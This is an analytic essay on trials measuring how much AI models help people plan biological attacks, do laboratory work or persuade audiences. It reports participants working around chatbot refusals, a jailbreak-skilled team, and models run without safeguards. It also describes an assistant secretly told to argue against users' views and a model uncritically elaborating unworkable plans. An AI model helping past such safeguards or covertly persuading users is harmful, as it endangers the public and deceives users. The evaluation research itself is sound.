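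Repeated marginal comparisons can miss uplift that accumulates across releases. Suppose each new model makes a task 5 percent easier than the previous one, and testers compare it only with the tools already available. Each of ten releases would look harmless, but together they would make the task about 63 percent easier. A fixed baseline from before chatbots avoids this problem, but it gets harder to reconstruct as search engines include more AI and fewer people remember how to do the work without it.

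## Trials that score written plans and answers

Human uplift trials include the comparison group that GAO's study seems to have lacked, so testers can measure the baseline instead of estimating it. In most trials so far, participants have written text, such as a plan, a laboratory protocol or answers to questions, and testers have scored it.

### How a trial works

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the steps in unusual detail. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Without random assignment, the more motivated or skilled people might have ended up with the model, and their advantage would have looked like uplift.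 Random assignment evens out such differences in large groups, but small groups can still differ by chance.

People in the control group could use any website or database, but OpenAI disqualified anyone who used generative AI, including the kind now common in search engines. People in the other group could use GPT-4 as much or as little as they liked, and some never used it. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to GPT-4, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well.

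Each participant had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The tasks dealt with different organisms, so that nobody could combine the answers into one usable procedure. Specialists wrote a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. An expert then scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which participants had access to GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores.

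The researchers then compare the groups' average scores. The relative uplift is the AI group's average divided by the control group's, and the absolute uplift is the AI group's average minus the control group's.

Last, they calculate a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least this large by luck if the model had no effect. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called statistically significant.

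### Two early studies

In OpenAI's trial, access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. People with the model didn't finish faster or find the tasks easier, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

That last result depended on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. The researchers used it because they had made many comparisons, and about one in 20 will pass the 0.05 test by luck when there is no real difference. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only that. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics objected to the correction for this reason. Their objection was reasonable because,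 as OpenAI acknowledged, a missed danger can be worse than a false alarm in a safety test. But picking out the one favourable comparison afterwards isn't sound either. The result is best read as weak evidence of a small gain.

The larger gain for experts doesn't show that experts benefit more. OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The students' result therefore depends on the model's willingness to answer as well as its capability.

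In the same month, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan.

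Four biology experts and four security experts rated each plan from 1 to 9, discussed their disagreements and rated it again. The researchers combined the biological rating *B* and the operational rating *O* into a viability score:

$$V = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

This formula penalises plans that are strong on one side and weak on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37, whereas a simple average would have been 2.88.

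The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the other teams averaged 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). All the plans had serious problems. One chatbot refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The other answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers. One team said the second chatbot had been giving it the information it needed, but that team scored lowest of the 12, which suggests that users' satisfaction is a poor guide to uplift.

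The people on a team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added three teams, all with chatbots. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and they placed last and third from last among all 15 teams. The other team, made up of people skilled at jailbreaking, scored highest, at 5.24. But its members did well mainly by reading the scientific literature carefully, and its plan did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

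Walsh thought both organisations had overstated their conclusions. RAND's announcement said that language models don't increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although the study tested only planning, and only with models from summer 2023.

### Anthropic's plan-writing trials

By 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Experts at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

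The control group scored 25 percent on average, while people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The uplift from Opus 4 was 38 percentage points, or 2.53 times the control group's score. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a relative uplift of 5 would mean significant additional risk. But with a control score of 25 percent, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. A higher control score lowers the maximum possible ratio, so a fixed threshold can become impossible to reach even when a model helps a great deal. Anthropic didn't treat a result below 5 as reassuring, and said it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards.

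The figures also depend on the rubric. Anthropic first published an uplift of 2.1 for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. Deloitte put the uplift from the same model at 1.53 under a revised rubric.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these trials as an update to RAND's finding and credits the difference to better models. Better models are probably part of the explanation, since the stronger model helped more in Anthropic's own trial. But RAND's teams also faced refusals, which Anthropic removed, and the two studies used different people, tasks and scoring. The change from no measurable uplift to 2.53 therefore can't be read as a measure of two years' progress.

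Anthropic was unusual in running such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. It does not include OpenAI's study of GPT-4, which was by then 18 months old.

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a later trial with more knowledgeable participants, in which biologists with doctorate-level training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol. The rubric included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than the control group, which had only six people. But even the best protocol had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. Having fewer mistakes to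 find and correct does help the user, but a biologist who can correct them already has much of the necessary skill.

Ten more biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic scenario. All ten had the model, so the graders had to judge from the plans how much it had helped. They judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, which would make a plan longer and more detailed but no better.

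### Novices, experts and models working alone

The most thorough study of written answers, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), covers tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The eight sets of tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming and a design problem. Participants had from 90 minutes for a single question to 13 hours for the design problem.

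Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Comparing each person's results with and without AI controls for differences in ability. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one task, either with AI or without. People working with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one against another. People working without AI had to avoid even the AI summaries in Google's search results.

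People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The average scores on four tasks show how the choice of formula affects the ranking:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Practical questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| A biology programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |
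| The long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

AI helped most with the virology questions when measured by the ratio, but most with programming when measured by the difference. Someone worried about a rare ability becoming more common might prefer the ratio, while someone counting how many people could now do the task would want the difference.

Across all tasks, the paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, so, like those in the study by Gill and colleagues, it sounds larger than the change in the share of correct answers. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a large effect, and even the low end of the interval is well above 1, the odds ratio for no effect.

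The design problem was the exception, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding and selecting information, which is also where Hadley expects chatbots to help. The evidence for this is thin, since only 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions.

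Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. They scored 27.7 percent on the virology questions, where experts averaged 22.2 percent, and 41.3 percent on the pathogen questions, where experts averaged 31.0 percent. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5 percent to the novices' 25.3 percent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. Outscoring experts under these conditions is a real change, but it doesn't make a novice an expert.

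The models often did better without the novices. On the molecular biology questions, models working alone scored 49.2 percent, nearly twice as much as the novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, models scored 60.5 percent and novices with AI 42.2. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a second ratio for this comparison, which they call synergy:

$$S = \frac{\text{person with AI}}{\max(\text{person alone},\ \text{AI alone})}$$

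A value above 1 means the person and the model together do better than either alone. In molecular biology the value was about 0.5, so the model gave the novices uplift, but they used only part of what it could do. A test of the model alone would have overstated what these novices could achieve. The gap may close even if the models don't improve, because novices who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, and people may learn to defer more.

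The novices scored 27.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, while the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. However, a few participants had found questions from the test online, and the researchers stopped it early, so the novices' higher score is poor evidence that people add something to the models.

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use is also weaker than it looks. Almost 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, but this might be because their questions never triggered one. A question about a failed experiment can look like ordinary science, and a chatbot may have good reason to answer it. Someone who asked for help with an attack might have had more difficulty.

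### Small samples and missing controls

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks, including the OpenAI and RAND studies and several by Anthropic. They found inadequate samples, missing control conditions, and scoring too inconsistent to compare the studies. Their table gives no sample size for four of the nine, and only OpenAI had released its data. Eight covered biological, chemical or similar weapons, and one covered hacking. None covered the shootings, vehicle attacks and ordinary bombings that terrorists are much more likely to attempt.

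Small samples make "no significant difference" easy to misread. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of a chatbot, calculated from RAND's published figures, runs from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study therefore can't exclude a gain of 0.8 points, which would be substantial given an average plan score of about 3.5. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would worry them, and then recruit enough people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. Researchers who want to claim that a model is safe should also run an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect of that size.

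Larger trials are more expensive, and they teach more people about biological threats, which is why OpenAI deliberately limited its number of participants. With a hundred participants, its trial could detect only a very large effect. To reduce the number of trials needed, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. They would save human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. There is little data for this yet, with only nine evaluations, most of which use different tasks and scales.

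They also prefer relative uplift because a ratio has no units, which they say allows comparison between studies that score different things. This works only if a score of zero means no ability, but OpenAI's and RAND's scales both start at 1. Suppose two groups average 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, a ratio of 2. If the same scale were numbered from 0 to 9, the same answers would score 1 and 3, a ratio of 3. Their table puts RAND's ratio of 0.94 beside Anthropic's 2.5, which is therefore misleading unless the reader also looks at how each study scored its plans.

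Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning, but a small trial can produce one by luck. If one person in 20 could do a task without AI, a control group of eight would contain nobody who could about two times in three. A single success in the group with AI would then make the ratio infinite.

Their proposal for proxy tasks is more tentative. They would describe each task by features such as the expertise, materials and time it needs, and calculate how similar a harmless task is to a dangerous one. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. This could show that some proxies are useless, but it can't fully validate a good one, because that would require measuring how well people do the dangerous task itself.

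### What a score leaves out

*Principles and Guidelines* warns that longer or more fluent answers can inflate scores, and OpenAI saw signs of this. People with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, but the company suggested that the control group may have found some of the same details and not written them down. Not telling graders who used AI doesn't solve this problem, and they may guess anyway. In the novice study, answers written with AI averaged about 38 words longer, contained more step-by-step lists and were slightly less clear.

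Fluency can't explain that study's main result, though, because many of its questions had fixed answers, and writing well couldn't raise a participant's score on those. The study's gains are therefore better evidence of real help than a similar rise in marks for an essay or plan, although choosing the right answer from a list is easier than knowing what to do without one.

Rubrics can also hide useful differences. In OpenAI's trial, anyone who missed an early step lost the marks for the later ones. This makes sense if an early mistake would ruin everything after it, but Walsh points out that a person who got one early step wrong could score about as low as someone who knew nothing. A chatbot that corrected that one mistake would appear to have taught the person the whole procedure.

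When there is no answer key, the result can depend on a few judges. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably couldn't replace top experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons. But it objects that the conclusion relied heavily on subjective judgements by possibly fewer than ten experts, and that no third party had checked the evidence.

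Trials of this kind barely measure propaganda value. Participants work on an attack plan because researchers have asked them to, so a chatbot that made a hesitant person more willing would not raise their scores. This keeps encouragement from inflating the measure of operational uplift, but the trials can't show whether encouragement occurs. The novice study offers one hint. People with AI felt more confident throughout, which was partly justified because they were right more often. But they were still overconfident, since even when they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. A beginner might become overconfident in the same way after reading one of *Inspire*'s guides.

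A correct answer also doesn't show that the person who wrote it could carry it out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but their participants never handled a sample or a piece of equipment. They produced what Kenney calls techne, even when the questions were about practical problems. Anthropic likewise says that a large gap would remain between a perfect protocol and a successful experiment, even for experts. Trials in real laboratories can test that gap directly. OpenAI had already found that a quick search turned up step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice, yet biological terrorism remained rare. It concluded that a lack of laboratory access and scientific expertise was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information.

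## Trials that test whether people can do the work

Few researchers have put novices in a laboratory, some with AI and some without, and checked what they could make. One public trial had 153 participants. The others were pilots with ten people or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly science undergraduates with little laboratory experience, tried to teach themselves basic molecular biology in 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, including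 the AI summaries in search results. The models ran without the filters that companies use to catch dangerous biology requests, so refusals should have mattered less than they did for RAND's teams.

The trial had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed its core, because together they represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless proxy that can't reproduce by itself. The researchers used unrelated materials for each task so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. They told participants what to achieve but left them to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. Participants could try as often as they liked.

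Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial: they recorded their main measure of success before it began, so they couldn't pick a more flattering one afterwards. Participants handed in samples under code names, and the scientists who tested the samples didn't know who had used AI. After the sessions ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for the virus task because they had supplied too little material for people to reach the original one easily. They did this before finding out who was in which group, which makes the change less suspicious than it would normally be.

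| Task | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing human cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring genetic material | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| **All three core tasks (main measure)** | **4 (5.2%)** | **5 (6.6%)** |

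The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main measure. None of these differences was statistically significant.

### What four successes against five can show

The two usual formulas for uplift give these results for the main measure:

$$\text{difference} = \frac{4}{77} - \frac{5}{76} = 5.2\% - 6.6\% = -1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{4/77}{5/76} = 0.79$$

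Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The AI group succeeded slightly less often, but if two more people in it had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8 percent and the ratio 1.18.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Because both intervals include no effect, the result isn't statistically significant. But they also include the possibility that AI doubled a novice's chance of success, so the trial doesn't show that uplift was zero.

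The p-value was 0.76, so a result like this would be common if AI had no effect. That doesn't mean there is a 76 percent chance that AI doesn't help.

The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent), which many people would consider worrying.

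Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had also been too optimistic about the novices, expecting success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The trial contradicts their predicted gain of 15 percentage points, which is well outside the interval for the difference, but not their predicted ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI didn't turn many novices into capable laboratory workers, but weaker evidence about how much it multiplied a small chance of success.

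### Signs of a smaller effect

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered one.

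The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of those without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). But the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks. With the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used, even this result would not have been significant.

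People with AI also got further when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up again at each later step. Still, an attacker who gets further before failing may be closer to succeeding next time, and a pass-or-fail score would miss that progress.

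### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein related to insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The work took three days, and each person could make two attempts.

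| | ChatGPT and internet (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 | 2 |

Three people in the AI group succeeded, compared with one in the other group. With groups this small, luck alone would give the AI group at least that big a lead about a quarter of the time. The gap shrank to one person after the second attempt. Staff also helped people who got stuck, sometimes by working with them on a better prompt, so the results don't show what either group could have done alone.

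Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result. They argue that studies of this kind shouldn't aim for one, because people vary too much, and should instead record in detail where people go wrong. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, but some users found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work down. Such observations can explain why a chatbot helps or fails, but a government would need a large comparison to learn how much more dangerous it makes people.

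### Choosing a harmless substitute

Both trials depend on proxy tasks, and Romero-Severson and colleagues list what makes a good one. First, the task should be safe, even if a novice makes a mistake. It should also resemble work a particular kind of attacker would have to do, and have results that don't depend on an observer's opinion. It should have separate stages, so that someone who fails one can still try the next. It should be hard enough that few or no people can do it without AI, since a task everybody can already do leaves no room for uplift.

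The Active Site trial shows that a task can also be too hard. When only one person in 15 succeeds without AI, a trial needs many participants to detect even a doubling of that rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues had the opposite problem, since three of their five participants without AI completed the work, although with some help. Researchers have to guess the right difficulty before they begin. In the Active Site trial, DNA assembly and virus production turned out much harder than pilot tests had suggested, and growing cells much easier.

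A task that measures skill well can still be a poor model of an attack. Active Site says its virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. Its participants also didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or connect the stages into one process. These omissions make the success rates a poor estimate of how many novices could finish a real project. Their effect on uplift is harder to predict, because both groups had the same advantages. If a chatbot is good at finding suppliers or choosing equipment, a trial that provides the materials and equipment won't measure that help.

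### Why good answers and good work come apart

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on questions about problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Zhang and colleagues found large gains when novices used similar models for biology tasks on a computer. But people with o3 and its rivals finished Active Site's core tasks no more often than people without them.

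Tacit knowledge is one possible explanation, though it doesn't fit all the results neatly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which takes manual skill and a trained eye that specialists usually learn from a mentor. The AI group also did no better at DNA assembly, even though much of it is planning on a computer, which a chatbot should be good at.

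Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the answer in participants' chats and notebooks. In the AI group, 60 people ordered materials for DNA assembly, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having ordered the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, which suggested that the rest had failed at the hands-on work. But many had also ordered wrong materials, and then used those instead. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people whose plan could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, or 41 percent, about twice the rate the original count implied.

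The models often gave wrong advice, especially when people asked vague or badly worded questions. This suggests that benchmarks differ from real use in a way that has little to do with manual skill. Specialists write benchmark questions and know which facts to include and which terms to use, which a novice may not.

If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose a good plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Practical skill was also an obstacle, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. If so, part of the gap between text scores and laboratory results could close without any improvement in people's practical skills.

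A high score on a text test is therefore weak evidence that a novice could do the work, and Zhang and colleagues' results shouldn't be read as a forecast of laboratory success. A low score is more reassuring, because a model that can't answer a specialist's clear question is unlikely to help a confused beginner. But newer models seldom score low. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many benchmark tasks no longer usefully distinguish between models, and that recent gains have come mainly on the hard tasks thought to matter most for real risks.

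Laboratory trials also reveal when people overestimate a chatbot. Between the second and eighth weeks at Active Site, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Written exercises rarely correct people in this way, because a bad plan can look complete on paper. The result also suggests that a chatbot's reputation can encourage people who have never tested its advice, which would be propaganda value rather than operational uplift.

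### What a real attacker might do differently

The trials could understate the danger. Active Site's participants got four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. More practice might help, but people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. A determined attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the trial forbade. He could join a team or ask a specialist for advice, while Active Site's participants worked alone and couldn't post questions online.

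Experts may be a greater concern than novices because they already have the skills novices lack and can spot bad advice, but neither trial tested them. In METR's essay on one of the trials, Luca Righetti, a senior author on that trial, writes that he expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the work is new.

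The trials also made the work easier than it would be in an attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, paid time and safety staff nearby, and they could fail as often as they liked without attracting suspicion. The militants Kenney described couldn't practise that freely, and a chatbot can't change this by explaining a technique well.

How much these difficulties matter depends on the attack. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest form of biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists count too much on inexperience to stop novices. If they are right, the success of so many beginners at growing cells matters more than the failure of most to complete all three core tasks. But growing cells in a stocked laboratory is only one skill, and neither trial tested the harder work of turning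 such skills into a weapon. The trials also provide little evidence about bombings or shootings, which need different materials and practice.

Forecasters saw laboratory uplift as only one part of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Active Site's result brought their estimates of biological risk closer together, and METR reports that several people lowered theirs somewhat. These estimates are opinions about rare events, but the changes in them suggest that a trial can change minds even when its main result isn't statistically significant.

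The result is also getting old. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. METR puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million, with four people working on it for more than a year. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, and he suggests holding them about twice a year to check how informative the quicker text tests are.

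For now, the evidence on newer models comes mostly from those text and computer tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments, including failed ones and ambiguous images. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than exam questions are, and they cover a kind of help that novices need when an experiment goes wrong. But the agents receive the data ready-made, so a good score doesn't show that a novice could carry out the experiment.

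## Measuring persuasion and recruitment directly

Human uplift trials barely measure propaganda value. Researchers who study persuasion instead randomly assign some people to read a text or talk to a chatbot, give others something neutral or nothing, and then ask everyone for their opinions. The difference between the groups' average answers is the effect of the material.

### Articles by propagandists and by a machine

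In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues reported an early experiment of this kind. They took six short articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns, then used GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to write three articles on each topic. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims on all six. Their answers on the four topics they hadn't read about served as the control.

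| What people read | Agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, written from better-edited examples | 46.4% |
| The propagandists' own articles | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from better-edited examples | 52.7% |

As with operational uplift, the result depends on the baseline. Reading GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points compared with reading nothing, but this was 3.9 points less than the propagandists' articles did. A group with competent writers would not have become more persuasive by switching to GPT-3, though it could have produced more articles with less work.

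The 52.7 percent in the last row is probably too high. The researchers used the readers' responses to pick the best article on each topic, so the figure partly reflects luck, and a propagandist would have to guess which article would do best or pay for his own test. The claims were also obscure. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Someone who first reads this in a news article may well say it is true without caring about it or remembering it a week later.

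*Generative propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a real propaganda site with Russian backing. People read its articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after it adopted AI. In *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, Dolan (2025) reports that the site published much more with AI, and that readers found the articles no less credible or persuasive. More articles don't automatically bring more readers, though, because competitors for attention can use the same tools.

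A violent group's supporters may be harder to please than survey respondents. AI lets a group write faster and more cheaply, but in their 2024 study *AI Extremism*, Stephane Baele and Lewys Brace describe three drawbacks. The first is poorer writing, which they expect to matter less as models improve. The second, which they call "legitimacy hazard", is that supporters may think less of a group because it relies on AI. The third, "authenticity depletion", is that supporters may come to see the material or its producers as inauthentic. The last two are hard to tell apart in practice, since a follower who finds a sermon fake will probably think less of whoever published it. Jihadist groups may be most at risk, because their followers look to scripture and recognised scholars for authority.

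Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive to ordinary audiences. But someone reading about tax policy has no particular reason to care who wrote the message, while a follower who wants guidance from a religious authority does.

### Arguing with a chatbot

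A chatbot can also try to persuade its own user. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, which made the conversation 41 percent more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points, or 52 percent. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

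In these experiments, giving the models personal information about someone made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. Many people worry that a chatbot will use what it knows about them to manipulate them. This result is reassuring about messages tailored to a person's age or politics, but it doesn't tell us much about a chatbot that someone has confided in for months.

The 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled people, the relevant baseline for a group that already has human recruiters. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also outperformed professional fundraisers. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect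 had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

The participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Propaganda value differs from operational uplift here because an attacker who follows a false instruction will probably fail, while a false accusation can persuade someone as well as a true one.

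In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs closer to extremism. They found that a chatbot could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it, although more of the large changes were decreases. Correcting people afterwards reversed the harm. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, presumably because few accurate claims support them. A chatbot can therefore also have the opposite of propaganda value, which a test that measures only harm would miss.

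### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In most of these experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a subject with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the participant's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants had an ordinary assistant, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

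The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, the open conversation would move someone from the exact middle to above 64 percent of people, and the secret persuasion would move them to above 51 percent.

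One reason was that the subject seldom came up. Although the researchers added prompts about economics to the site, 40 percent of the people with the biased assistant never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But this can't be the whole explanation, and a passing remark evidently persuades people much less than an argument does. If all the change happened among the other 60 percent, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

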